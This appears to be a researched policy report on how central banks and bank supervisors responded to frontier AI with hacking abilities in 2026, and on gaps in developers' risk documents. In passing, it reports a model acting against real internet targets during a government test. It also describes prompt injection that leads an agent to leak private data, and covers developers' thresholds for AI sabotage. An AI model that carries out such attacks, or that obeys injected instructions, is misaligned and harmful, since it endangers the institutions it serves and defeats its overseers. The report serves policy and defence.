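# How financial regulators and central banks are responding to frontier AI, and what developers' risk documents do not tell them

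## Central banks, bank supervisors and AI developers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop and release them. Since April 2026, finance ministries, central banks and bank supervisors have treated these models as a possible threat to financial stability. A financial system is stable if it can withstand stress and keep providing payments, credit and settlement (the final handover of money and securities after a trade).

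The worry is mostly about computer security. A model that programs well enough can find flaws in the software that banks run on and write code to break in through them. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, argues that frontier models reduce the expertise, time and resources needed for a sophisticated attack. It adds that defenders can use the same skills to find flaws and respond to attacks faster.

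### The authorities

A finance ministry runs the government's budget and drafts the laws that govern banks. In the United States, this is the Treasury, led by Secretary Scott Bessent.

A central bank issues the currency and sets interest rates. In April 2026, Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, named its two goals as maximum employment and stable prices (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chair Powell’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). Central banks usually also run or oversee the systems banks use to pay one another, and they lend to sound banks that run short of cash in a panic.

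A bank supervisor is the public authority that checks whether banks are sound and follow the rules. Its examiners inspect a bank's books and computer systems and question its managers, and the supervisor can order the bank to change what it does. The supervisor is often part of the central bank, so a central bank governor who talks about AI may also be speaking as a supervisor. The Federal Reserve supervises many American banks, the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest ones in the euro area, and the Bank of England supervises British banks through its Prudential Regulation Authority.

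Several international bodies work alongside these authorities but have much less power. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), chaired by Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, brings together senior officials from the finance ministries, central banks and supervisors of the G20 countries and Spain, according to the German regulator BaFin's page *Financial Stability Board*. The FSB monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. National authorities then put the policies into effect, according to the FSB's mandate.

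*Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by The Star, reported that the FSB had mostly played a minor role on cyber risk because some members do not want to be open in a group that includes China. That left much of the work to the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies. Martin Moloney, the FSB's deputy secretary general, gave a related reason in December 2026. According to CNA's *Global watchdogs unclear on best toolkit to mitigate growing cyber risks*, he said that governments treat these threats as matters of national security and may disagree about what to do.

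The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors the European Union's financial system as a whole. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal, the ESRB's main tools are warnings, which it may make public, and recommendations. It cannot compel anyone to act, but an authority that receives a recommendation must follow it or explain why it has not. Banco de España calls this principle "act or explain" in *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)*.

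The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviews the economy of every member country, publishes what it finds and lends to governments in trouble. Twice a year, a committee of ministers and central bank governors, the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), advises the IMF on the direction of its work. The committee usually proceeds by consensus and takes no formal votes, according to the IMF's *Statements Given on the Occasion of the International Monetary and Financial Committee* (2026).

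The bodies with the widest view of the financial system cannot give orders to a bank, let alone an AI company. National and euro-area supervisors can give orders to banks, but each sees only part of the system.

### One sound bank and a stable system

A bank is sound when it has enough capital (the owners' money, which takes losses first) to survive plausible losses, and enough cash to pay what it owes. Until 2008 regulators concentrated on checking this firm by firm (microprudential oversight), according to Banque de France's *Overview of recommendations adopted by the European Systemic Risk Board*. But in that year's financial crisis, banks that looked healthy individually got into trouble together because they had lent to each other and bought similar assets. In April 2009 the G20 leaders committed to overseeing "systemic risk" as well, which the Banque de France (2026) defines as the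 risk that disruptions could affect the stability of the entire system. This second kind of oversight is called macroprudential.

Cyber attacks fit awkwardly into both, because regulators built much of this apparatus around financial losses. They make banks hold some capital against cyber attacks, along with lawsuits and rogue employees, and banks have sometimes complained that nobody can measure such risks well, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). But capital only pays for damage and cannot restart a payment system, so a bank with plenty of it can still leave its customers unable to pay their rent for a week. Moloney said in December that more capital was not necessarily the right tool against cyber attacks.

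Supervisors want operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep critical services running, or to restore them quickly, when systems fail or are attacked. This can conflict with security in the narrow sense of stopping an intruder. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note on British proposals, explains that a bank may have to cancel the credentials its own programs use, or take systems offline, to contain an attack. Even if this stops the attacker, it can interrupt a service for longer than the bank's "impact tolerance", the limit it has set for disruption to that service.

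Concentration risk is the danger that firms relying on the same few suppliers will fail together. Competing banks run on the same operating systems and rent computers from the same cloud companies. Authorities may directly oversee a supplier that many financial firms rely on heavily, usually called a critical third party. A failure at such a supplier can cause sector-level harm, which is damage that spreads through an industry beyond the firm first affected.

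Frontier AI matters for concentration risk in two distinct ways. First, a model may help an attacker find a flaw in software that hundreds of banks share, even if none of those banks uses AI. Second, banks that build services on one developer's model depend on that developer, so an outage or a fault in the model would affect all of them at once.

### What developers write about their models

AI developers describe danger in terms that originated outside finance. A developer's safety framework is its standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer's own policy requires it to add safeguards.

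A developer's risk documents are its system cards and risk reports. In a system card, the developer reports the tests it ran on a particular model and the safeguards it put in place. In a risk report, the developer makes a case for how much risk its models pose, given what they can do and the safeguards around them.

An AI developer's own staff write all of its risk documents, sometimes with contributions from outside testers. The intended readers are customers, researchers, the press and governments in general. Bank supervisors neither commission nor approve the documents. A supervisor can demand internal papers from a bank, but generally not from an AI developer unless the law treats the developer as a supplier to banks.

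### April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. The reason was the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of vulnerabilities that the software's makers had not known about, in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in firewalls, and it let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

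The maintainers of that software had already fixed these flaws when Anthropic described them. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets a company prove later what it knew at the time, so outsiders could not check the claim of "thousands" that day. None of the examples concerned a bank's own systems. The closest one Bloomberg found was a browser flaw that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

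At eight o'clock on the same morning Bessent and Powell sat down at the Treasury with the heads of seven large banks. The names are in the Federal Reserve's *Chair Powell's calendar* (2026):

- Brian Moynihan, Bank of America
- Charlie Scharf, Wells Fargo
- David Solomon, Goldman Sachs
- Jane Fraser, Citigroup
- Robin Vince, BNY
- Ronald O'Hanley, State Street
- Ted Pick, Morgan Stanley

Press reports later that week listed only five of the banks, leaving out BNY and State Street. The omission matters a little because those two are custody banks, which hold securities and process trades for other institutions, so trouble at either would spread widely. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, according to *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

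The calendar entry covers half an hour and gives no topic, but Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, publicly confirmed that Bessent and Powell had discussed the cyber risks with the bankers. Bloomberg called the meeting urgent and wrote that the two men had "summoned" Wall Street's leaders, though it also reported that many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry gathering. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was systemic and unrelated to the Trump administration's separate dispute with Anthropic, which was then in court.

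Other countries responded within days. Canada's finance ministry and central bank met bank executives on 10 April and discussed Mythos, among other topics. South Korea's financial regulator called an emergency meeting with industry bodies, which spent much of it trying to work out what was known (Insurance Journal, *Asia Regulators Raise Scrutiny on Banks Amid Mythos AI Fears*). On 12 April, IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva said in a television interview that the world could not yet protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks (CBS News, *Full transcript*, 2026).

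The IMF and the World Bank then held their spring meetings in Washington, and accounts differ on how prominent Mythos was there. A Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, reported that concern over the model dominated discussions. A Bloomberg article carried by The Star said the war in the Middle East dominated, with Mythos adding "a layer of dread".

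The official papers fit the second account better. The French finance ministry's summary of the G7 finance meeting covers the war, critical minerals and Ukraine but doesn't mention AI (Ministère de l'Économie, 2026), although two people told Bloomberg that those present had discussed an international framework for governing AI. The IMFC's closing statement, published on 17 April, lists AI as one of three sources of systemic risk to watch, along with digital assets and non-bank financial firms (IMF, 2026). The alarm was real, but it led to no written decision that week.

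Part of the difficulty was that few officials had seen Mythos. Bailey said at Columbia University that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", but he and his colleagues did not know enough to judge how big an advance it was. Morgan Stanley and BNY were already trying the model. A Europe-based senior executive at a big bank had not had the chance, and told the Financial Times it was too early to know how serious the matter was. Some European regulators complained that they were not being kept informed. Even the US Treasury's technology team was still seeking access that week, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg.

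### Who should find out, and who should act

ECB president Christine Lagarde said during the meetings that she did not think any governance framework existed for such models. If she is right, nobody is responsible for finding out what a new model means for banks or for acting on the findings, possibly within weeks. Bailey added that rules may miss their target or distort the technology if they come too early, and that things may already be out of control if the rules come too late.

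One option is for supervisors to put the burden on banks by pressing them to fix flaws and recover from attacks more quickly. The Monetary Authority of Singapore took this approach in April, when it told financial institutions to redouble their defences.

Another is to control the release of the model itself, so that defenders get it before attackers do. Hassett implied that the US government was already doing this when he said Anthropic had agreed to hold Mythos back until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement does not include that condition. In it, the company says only that it wants to develop better safeguards first.

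The third is to treat developers as suppliers to banks and oversee them directly, as the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) allows for critical technology suppliers. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said in Washington that his agency was "not starting from scratch" and had been hiring cyber specialists since it received powers over key IT suppliers.

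## What developers' risk documents cover

Whichever of these options an authority prefers, it needs to know what a new model could do to the financial system. Most of what developers publish on this is in their risk documents, which deal mainly with the abilities a model gives an attacker. These documents rarely mention banks, but several include economic damage or attacks on critical infrastructure (essential services such as power, water and payments) among the harms they consider. Anthropic also examines what could go wrong inside AI companies and governments that use its models.

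### Anthropic's policy and risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026, and the latest of these, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It sets thresholds for four abilities:

- helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make known chemical or biological weapons
- standing in for the world's few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon of this kind with effects on the scale of COVID-19 or worse
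- carrying out sabotage, inside an organisation that relies heavily on the model, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams, with AI research as the case Anthropic tests

Anthropic's policy no longer lists cyber attacks among the abilities it covers. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its paper *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published on 13 February, stated that every member's framework identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk. For Anthropic, it quoted version 2.2 of the policy, which listed sophisticated, destructive cyber attacks as an ability to investigate but set no fixed threshold. On 24 February, Anthropic introduced a new version, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic,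 2026), that removed the cyber entry.

Six weeks after that, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding software flaws. No threshold in the company's main safety policy required this, but the policy allowed extra precautions. A supervisor who had studied the policy that spring therefore could not have predicted the decision that mattered most to banks.

Anthropic has not declared cyber attacks out of scope. It writes that the policy concentrates on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it will meet any wider legal duties through separate documents. One of these is its less well-known Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a Californian law and which includes a formal process for assessing cyber risk. Anthropic says the framework covers cyber offence, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats,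 sabotage and loss of control, and that it sorts models into tiers for each.

Anthropic also thinks the law should cover more than its own list of thresholds does. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes testing rules for the largest developers that would address four kinds of catastrophic risk, including cyber risk.

The sabotage threshold comes closest to an analysis of sector deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, was published in February and covers eight ways a model might do lasting damage from inside an organisation. Six mostly concern Anthropic itself. The other two are sabotage of research at rival AI developers and of decisions in major governments. Anthropic adds in the policy that the threat may later extend to "other high-stakes settings". These could include a bank's payment operations, but Anthropic doesn't name any such settings,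 and sabotage would count only if it made a global catastrophe more likely.

Anthropic also admits in the February report that it knows less about how outsiders use its models than about how its own staff do. It expected the public, major governments and large technology companies to make substantial use of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Even a developer that wanted to write about banks would first have to find out how banks used its models.

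The results are verbal ratings. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new biological and chemical weapons low, with substantial uncertainty. For each threat, it considers how much risk its own models add and how high the risk would be if every AI developer had similar models and practices. The second assessment takes the industry-wide view that supervisors want, but it covers the AI industry rather than the financial sector.

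Anthropic published its second risk report in mid-August. The 186-page report covers the company's models as of 15 July. According to a review on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report has no chapter, rating or threshold for hacking, yet hacking caused more of the changes since February than anything else. In a British government test, Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, acted against real targets on the internet. Mainly because of this, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low".

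This makes the report awkward for a supervisor to use. An attack that a model launches by itself counts as misalignment, but none of the headings cover a criminal using the same model to carry out the same attack, even though the two attacks would look the same to the targeted bank.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyber risk out of its core threats. He understands the argument that hacking alone is not catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with it in practice. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The argument is reasonable if the document is meant to rank threats to humanity, but it is little help to a bank supervisor, because far less severe events can stop a country's payments.

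### Thresholds for hacking

The other large developers do set thresholds for hacking. The Forum's report describes four ways to define one. A developer can measure the computing power used in training, which is easy but reveals little about danger. It can test what the model is able to do. It can estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, which is the information people most want, but hardly anyone can calculate it reliably. Or it can describe a harmful outcome and assess how much the model helps to bring it about, which requires realistic scenarios that are hard to write.

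Most developers chose the second way, so their focus on capability partly reflects what they can measure. They commonly define the capability by whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or by whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish without human help.

The table compares the six members of the Forum. Anthropic's row describes its July 2026 policy, while the other thresholds come from what the Forum collected in January. A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

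| Developer | Threshold for hacking | Assumed attacker | Harm that counts | Finance or critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy | For weapons, people with basic training or a well-funded team; for sabotage, the AI itself | Existential threats or destabilised global systems | Neither appears in the thresholds |
| OpenAI | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: develops working zero-day attacks on many hardened critical systems, or plans and executes new kinds of attack | High: anyone who wants to attack at scale. Critical: the model itself, with little or no human help | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | "Critical systems", with no sector named |
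| Google | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not specified | Severe harm | Neither |
| Meta | Breaks into a well-protected corporate network by itself; finds and exploits critical zero-days before defenders can fix them; enables fraud on a large scale | Mostly the model itself; fraudsters | Compromised companies; widespread economic damage | Fraud against individuals and corporations |
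| Microsoft | High: helps with highly disruptive or destructive attacks. Critical: helps novices exploit major flaws, or experts defeat hardened targets | Low to medium skill; at the top level, experts too | Disruption and destruction | Critical infrastructure |
| Amazon | Helps to discover valuable flaws and automate attacks that use them | Moderate skill, such as undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | Not specified | Neither |

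Hacking is one of several risk areas in these frameworks. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, also tracks biological and chemical weapons and AI that improves itself. Version 3.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, adds harmful manipulation of people. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists both versions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its comparison of twelve developers' policies.

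OpenAI's entry under "harm" matters for finance because it counts economic damage even without deaths. A long enough failure of payments in a large economy might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Meta has a separate threshold for large-scale fraud, and Microsoft names critical infrastructure as a possible target. These frameworks therefore address economic harm more than critics often claim, but none of the thresholds in the table mentions a bank, a payment system or a supplier that many firms share.

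Several thresholds refer to "hardened" or well-protected targets. The Forum concedes that developers don't agree on what good protection is, or on how much help to an attacker is "significant". A large bank with excellent defences may also use a small, poorly defended firm to process its card statements, and a model below the threshold could still be good enough to break into that firm.

The frameworks also concentrate on unskilled attackers. The Forum notes that they generally include little about how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use a model, although these groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's top level is an exception. The Forum also leaves open how to count help spread across many people. A thousand novices who each become slightly more dangerous might overwhelm defenders even if none of them could bring down a bank alone. Supervisors would want to know about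 this combined risk, but a threshold applied to one attacker at a time can miss it.

The Forum still considers it an open question how test scores translate into risk. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into an isolated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Forum warns that the model may have seen published solutions to such exercises during training. It also warns that a cyber range, a more realistic test on a simulated network, may have no defenders. Banks do have defenders, so success on an undefended range may overstate what a model could do to a bank. Developers also use different tools to get the best out of a model, which makes their results hard to compare.

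In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the Critical level. Under the definition in the table, a model at that level can attack many hardened critical systems or carry out new kinds of attack with very little direction. That should worry a bank supervisor, but the definition does not indicate which systems are exposed or whether banks depend on any of them.

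Developers sort their safeguards in a similar way. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Anthropic's public model Fable 5 blocks requests by type of activity, including ransomware, denial of service (flooding a system until it stops responding) and attacks on the internet's backbone. Such a scheme puts a denial-of-service attack on a shop in the same category as one on a national payment system. This is sensible for a filter, which should stop both, but the categories don't show which industries attackers are targeting.

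Some of that information exists elsewhere. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in September, describes groups that misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. For each case, Anthropic tries to estimate how much faster, wider or deeper the attack was because of AI. It concludes that the danger is more pronounced across the whole course of an attack than in writing code that exploits a flaw. Risk documents mostly lack this kind of evidence about how models are used, although the report covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected.

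### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Laws in Europe and the United States now require developers to assess certain risks. Suppose an attacker uses a frontier model to stop card payments and bank transfers in one country for three days. Nobody dies and no money is stolen, but wages arrive late and some firms cannot pay their suppliers. Any bank supervisor would call this a disaster, but whether developers must assess the risk of it depends on which law applies.

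It would be in the European Union. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Under the code, cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The code sets no minimum death toll or financial loss, so a signatory should consider an attack like this one.

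Under the code, developers should also look for systemic risks beyond the four, and its examples include risks to critical sectors and to economic security. Payments could also fail if a developer switched off a model that many banks rely on. The developer could reasonably argue that this is a matter for its service contracts and not a systemic risk, because the AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's advanced capabilities, and an outage can happen with a mediocre model too.

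California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

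The three-day halt might not meet this definition, for two reasons. First, late wages are a serious nuisance, but the money still belongs to the same people, so it is doubtful that they have lost property. Stolen deposits would be a clearer case of lost property. Second, if a human hacker directs the model throughout, the attack may not meet the condition about oversight, however much the model helped. The definition does not cover the withdrawal of a model that banks depend on.

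The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". That wording fits frozen bank accounts better than California's does, because a depositor who cannot reach an account has arguably lost a right in money temporarily. The governor signed the law on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to SB 53, so this difference may not last. The original text also required the model to act without meaningful human intervention, except where weapons of mass destruction were involved.

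These definitions determine what developers have to tell the authorities. Under SB 53, as Anthropic described it when endorsing the bill, developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before they deploy powerful new models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and give it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. If a payments halt does not count as catastrophic, a developer can fulfil all these duties without considering one. Developers may choose to do more, and a cyber assessment made for the European code would contain some of the same material.

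### Three questions about Mythos Preview

A supervisor assessing what Mythos Preview meant for banks in April 2026 might have first asked whether the model could compromise software that banks share. Anthropic's documents answer this question best. The system card reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking tests. Chris Meserole (2026), executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, noted this result in *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to the US Congress in June. The flaws that the model had already found in operating systems and browsers also matter, because banks run on the same software as everyone else.

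So the answer was yes, at least for general-purpose software, but it is less clear for the specialised programs that keep accounts and send payment messages between banks. CyBench measures general skill at finding and exploiting flaws, so a perfect score suggests, but does not show, that those programs are at risk. Once models reach a perfect score, a test can no longer distinguish a better model from a good one. Meserole warned Congress that many public cyber tests are close to this point.

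The supervisor might next have asked which banks were using the model. A system card reports on the model itself, not on who uses it. A risk report could name the banks, but the policy lists the organisations Anthropic works with as an example of what the company may redact from the public version. There are ordinary commercial reasons to withhold the names, and a bank might not want attackers to know which tools it has. Outsiders learned from press reports that Morgan Stanley and BNY were trying Mythos Preview.

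What would happen if Anthropic withdrew the model? The Responsible Scaling Policy sets out in some detail what a risk report must contain:

- the threats and how Anthropic chose them
- the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour
- the safeguards and how well they work
- the risk that remains, and whether the benefits justify it

No item deals with customers who depend on a model. Anthropic could cover the subject under "additional relevant factors", but only if it considers the subject material to its own analysis. Most of the benefits that Anthropic weighs in the February report come from remaining a leading AI company, which lets it, for example, inform the world about AI and make safer practices practical for others.

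The last question was not urgent for Mythos Preview, since few banks had the model and those that did were only trying it. It matters more for Fable 5, which is available to everyone. According to ai.rud.is, Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but blocks a broader range of dangerous requests. If banks build Fable 5 into their daily work, withdrawing it for safety reasons could disrupt them, and a risk report that left this out would overstate how safe withdrawal is.

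### Why developers leave banks to others

Developers have good reasons for not writing about banks. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are general-purpose models, as Meserole told Congress, and hacking is one of their many abilities. A flaw in Linux is the same whether the server belongs to a bank, a hospital or a water company. Separate reports for each industry would repeat much of the same text, and the rest would be guesswork about systems the developer has never seen.

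The companies that deploy a model do know those systems. An AI agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps) depends on the model, the software around it, the computer environment it runs in and the outside tools it can reach. A bank usually controls at least the last two. Meserole warns that an agent becomes particularly dangerous when it can access private data, read material that strangers may have written, and send messages to the outside world, because a hidden instruction in that material may lead it to send the data to a thief. One remedy is to make sure that no single agent can do all three, which only the bank can check and enforce.

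Publication may also help attackers. If a developer reported that its model could break into a particular brand of payment software, attackers would know where to look, and banks might need weeks to install a fix without interrupting payments. Anthropic's policy allows it to remove information that others could use to cause harm, and most security researchers would probably do the same.

Finally, developers can point to existing channels for sharing information. American industries have information sharing and analysis centres, through which firms warn each other about attacks, and banks have run one since 1999. Developers share information voluntarily with the US government and, through the Forum, with each other. Meserole argues that building on these relationships is faster than creating new institutions. He also wants clearer guidance on how competition and export laws apply to such sharing,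 and on when the public could obtain what developers tell the government in confidence. He said he was not advocating particular policies, but the Forum is supported by industry, and its members would prefer not to write dozens of new reports.

Meserole is most concerned about small and under-resourced operators in sectors such as water, energy, healthcare and local government. He does not mention finance, perhaps because large banks spend heavily on security. But banks are also exposed through their suppliers, some of which are small.

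These reasons support leaving each bank to secure its own systems, but they are weaker when the danger comes from what banks have in common. If forty banks use the same program to exchange files and a new model can find a flaw in it, each bank can test its own copy, install the fix and report no problems. But none of them can see that the other thirty-nine use the program, that several will need to take it offline on the same day, or that payments will back up when they do. Similarly, if all forty use one developer's model to check for fraud, only someone who can see all their contracts knows that a single outage would disable those checks at every bank.

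Neither the developer nor financial supervisors can currently analyze sector-level harm alone, because each lacks information the other has. The developer knows what its model can do and has records of its direct customers, but those records may not include banks that use the model through another software company. Supervisors know which banks and payment systems matter most, but they learn about a new model's abilities late and from public documents.

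Concern about helping attackers justifies keeping findings confidential, but not withholding them from supervisors, who handle sensitive information about banks every day. Anthropic already gives the full text of its risk reports to at least 200 employees, and its policy provides for outside reviewers who would see almost everything and sign confidentiality agreements. Supervisors could receive the same version on similar terms. The policy currently calls for reviewers with expertise in testing AI models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, but not for any with knowledge of payment systems.

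## How model capabilities can harm the banking system

A frontier model can harm banks if attackers use it to break into them, or if banks use it themselves and it makes mistakes or suddenly becomes unavailable. The ESRB has set out, step by step, how attacks using a model's hacking skills could lead the public to lose confidence in banks.

### More flaws and less time to fix them

The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), which its General Board adopted on 25 June, is a formal notice that frontier models are a source of systemic risk to the EU's financial system. The ESRB's companion note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), gives the longer argument.

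Serious flaws in widely used software used to take skilled people a long time to find, so few turned up. Whoever found one would normally tell the software's maker privately and give it a set period, often 90 days, to write a fix, called a patch. Even after a flaw became public, attackers often had only a demonstration that an attack was possible in theory. Experts still needed days or weeks to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in, and adapt it to a particular bank. Banks used that time to test and install the patch.

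According to the ESRB, frontier models can write a working exploit in minutes or hours. They also find more flaws, partly because they can link several minor ones into a serious one. Patches help attackers too, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where to look for the flaw. Banks must then install the patch before attackers can use it to build an exploit. If a bank needs three days for testing and attackers need six hours, the bank is exposed for most of those three days even if it makes no mistakes. The ESRB calls such periods "unpatchable time windows".

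A bank that skips the tests risks installing a patch that breaks its systems. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, with no attacker involved. The ESRB's note describes this as the largest operational incident in history and cites estimates that it cost the Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. Regulation also requires banks to follow set procedures for testing and approving changes. The ESRB concedes that these procedures keep systems stable but can slow down defence.

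Banks face a similar choice after an intruder gets in. They can investigate carefully, which leaves the intruder more time inside, or let automatic defences shut systems down at once and risk interrupting services.

### The patching dilemma in numbers

A hypothetical example with invented figures shows how quickly patching becomes unmanageable. A bank can fully test and install 40 critical patches a week, and 0.2% of the patches it has tested still cause a fault. Then a new model comes into wide use, and 100 critical patches start arriving each week.

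If the bank fully tests every patch, its backlog grows by 60 patches a week and reaches 240 after four weeks. Clearing that backlog would take six weeks even if no more patches arrived. If the bank instead installs all 100 patches each week with less testing, it has no backlog, but suppose the failure rate rises to 1%. Expected faulty installations then go from 0.08 a week (40 × 0.2%), or about one every twelve weeks, to one a week (100 × 1%).

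It could also test 40 patches fully and rush the other 60. The table is based on the assumptions that the rushed patches fail at the same 1% rate and that faults occur independently.

| Choice | Backlog after four weeks | Expected faulty installations a week | Chance of at least one in a given week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything fully | 240 | 0.08 | 8% |
| Install everything with less testing | 0 | 1 | 63% |
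| Test 40, rush 60 | 0 | 0.68 | 49% |

The compromise helps less than one might hope, because the rushed patches cause nearly all the faults.

Banks can delay fixing many flaws, because many sit in systems that an outsider cannot reach and many faulty installations are trivial. Banks already rank flaws by how severe they are, how likely attackers are to use them and how much damage they could do, and leave the less urgent ones for later. But the ESRB points out that each flaw needs its own assessment, so the ranking can itself become the bottleneck. Leaving minor flaws open is also riskier when a model can combine them.

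The best solution would be to use models to speed up testing. If the hypothetical bank could raise its capacity from 40 to 100 patches a week without testing less carefully, it would no longer face the dilemma. So a lot depends on whether testing speeds up as much as discovery does. The ESRB thinks defenders will eventually gain more than attackers, as it says happened in earlier technological shifts, but that the benefits will take a few years to arrive. Meanwhile, many banks run old systems whose designers thought little about security, or wait for suppliers that are slow to produce patches.

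### From one bank to many

This becomes a problem for financial stability, not just for individual banks, because banks share so much software that many need the same patch in the same week, and an attacker can try one exploit on all of them.

Hurried patching can also spread a failure. When banks install a patch at different times, the first one to hit a problem can warn the others. If they all install it within hours, a fault in the patch takes them all down before any of them can give a warning. A bank that hurries, even for good reasons, therefore removes a small protection for the others.

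The ESRB distinguishes between "systematic" risk, where attackers hit many institutions independently, and "systemic" risk, where the combined damage impairs the financial system. The system has coped with cyber attacks until now because they rarely succeeded, seldom overlapped and were expensive to coordinate. Cheap, automated attacks weaken all three conditions. Payment, clearing (working out what each party owes after a trade) and settlement systems are particularly exposed because they often have no substitute that banks can quickly switch to, whereas customers of a failed bank can open accounts elsewhere.

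Suppliers are a common point of failure even without AI. About a fifth of cyber incidents at euro-area banks began at outside providers, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). Under DORA, financial firms keep a register of their technology suppliers, which should help supervisors see where dependencies overlap. But the ESRB warns that the registers might miss suppliers further down the chain and open-source components (software that anyone may use and volunteers often maintain). It also warns that some institutions don't have to keep a register.

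The last step is a loss of confidence. Depositors cannot inspect a bank's computer security, so after an attack on one bank they may wonder whether similar banks are safe. Repeated disruptions, even short ones, could make the system look fragile, and people may then move their money to banks or countries that seem safer. A bank with healthy loans can lose its funding this way. In November 2026 the ECB proposed, among other measures, telling customers to hold "sufficient cash" in case an attack hit their bank.

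Damage could also build up without a major incident. The ESRB describes banks spending more and more on security, which leaves less for their ordinary business, lowers their profits and makes them less able to withstand other shocks.

### How seriously to take the warning

The ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March 2026 to "severe" in June. The rating is a qualitative judgement, so a bank or finance ministry can't use it to work out how likely a systemic attack is in the coming year.

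Much of the mechanism is plausible whatever the exact abilities of today's models, because banks share software, patches reveal flaws, and hasty repairs cause outages. The case is weaker on the size of the effect. The ESRB acknowledges that there is little data on how the models perform in real use, though it finds the available evidence consistent. It doesn't estimate how many of the new flaws are in systems that banks depend on, or how many of those an outsider could reach. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether the typical bank faces 45 critical patches a week or 400.

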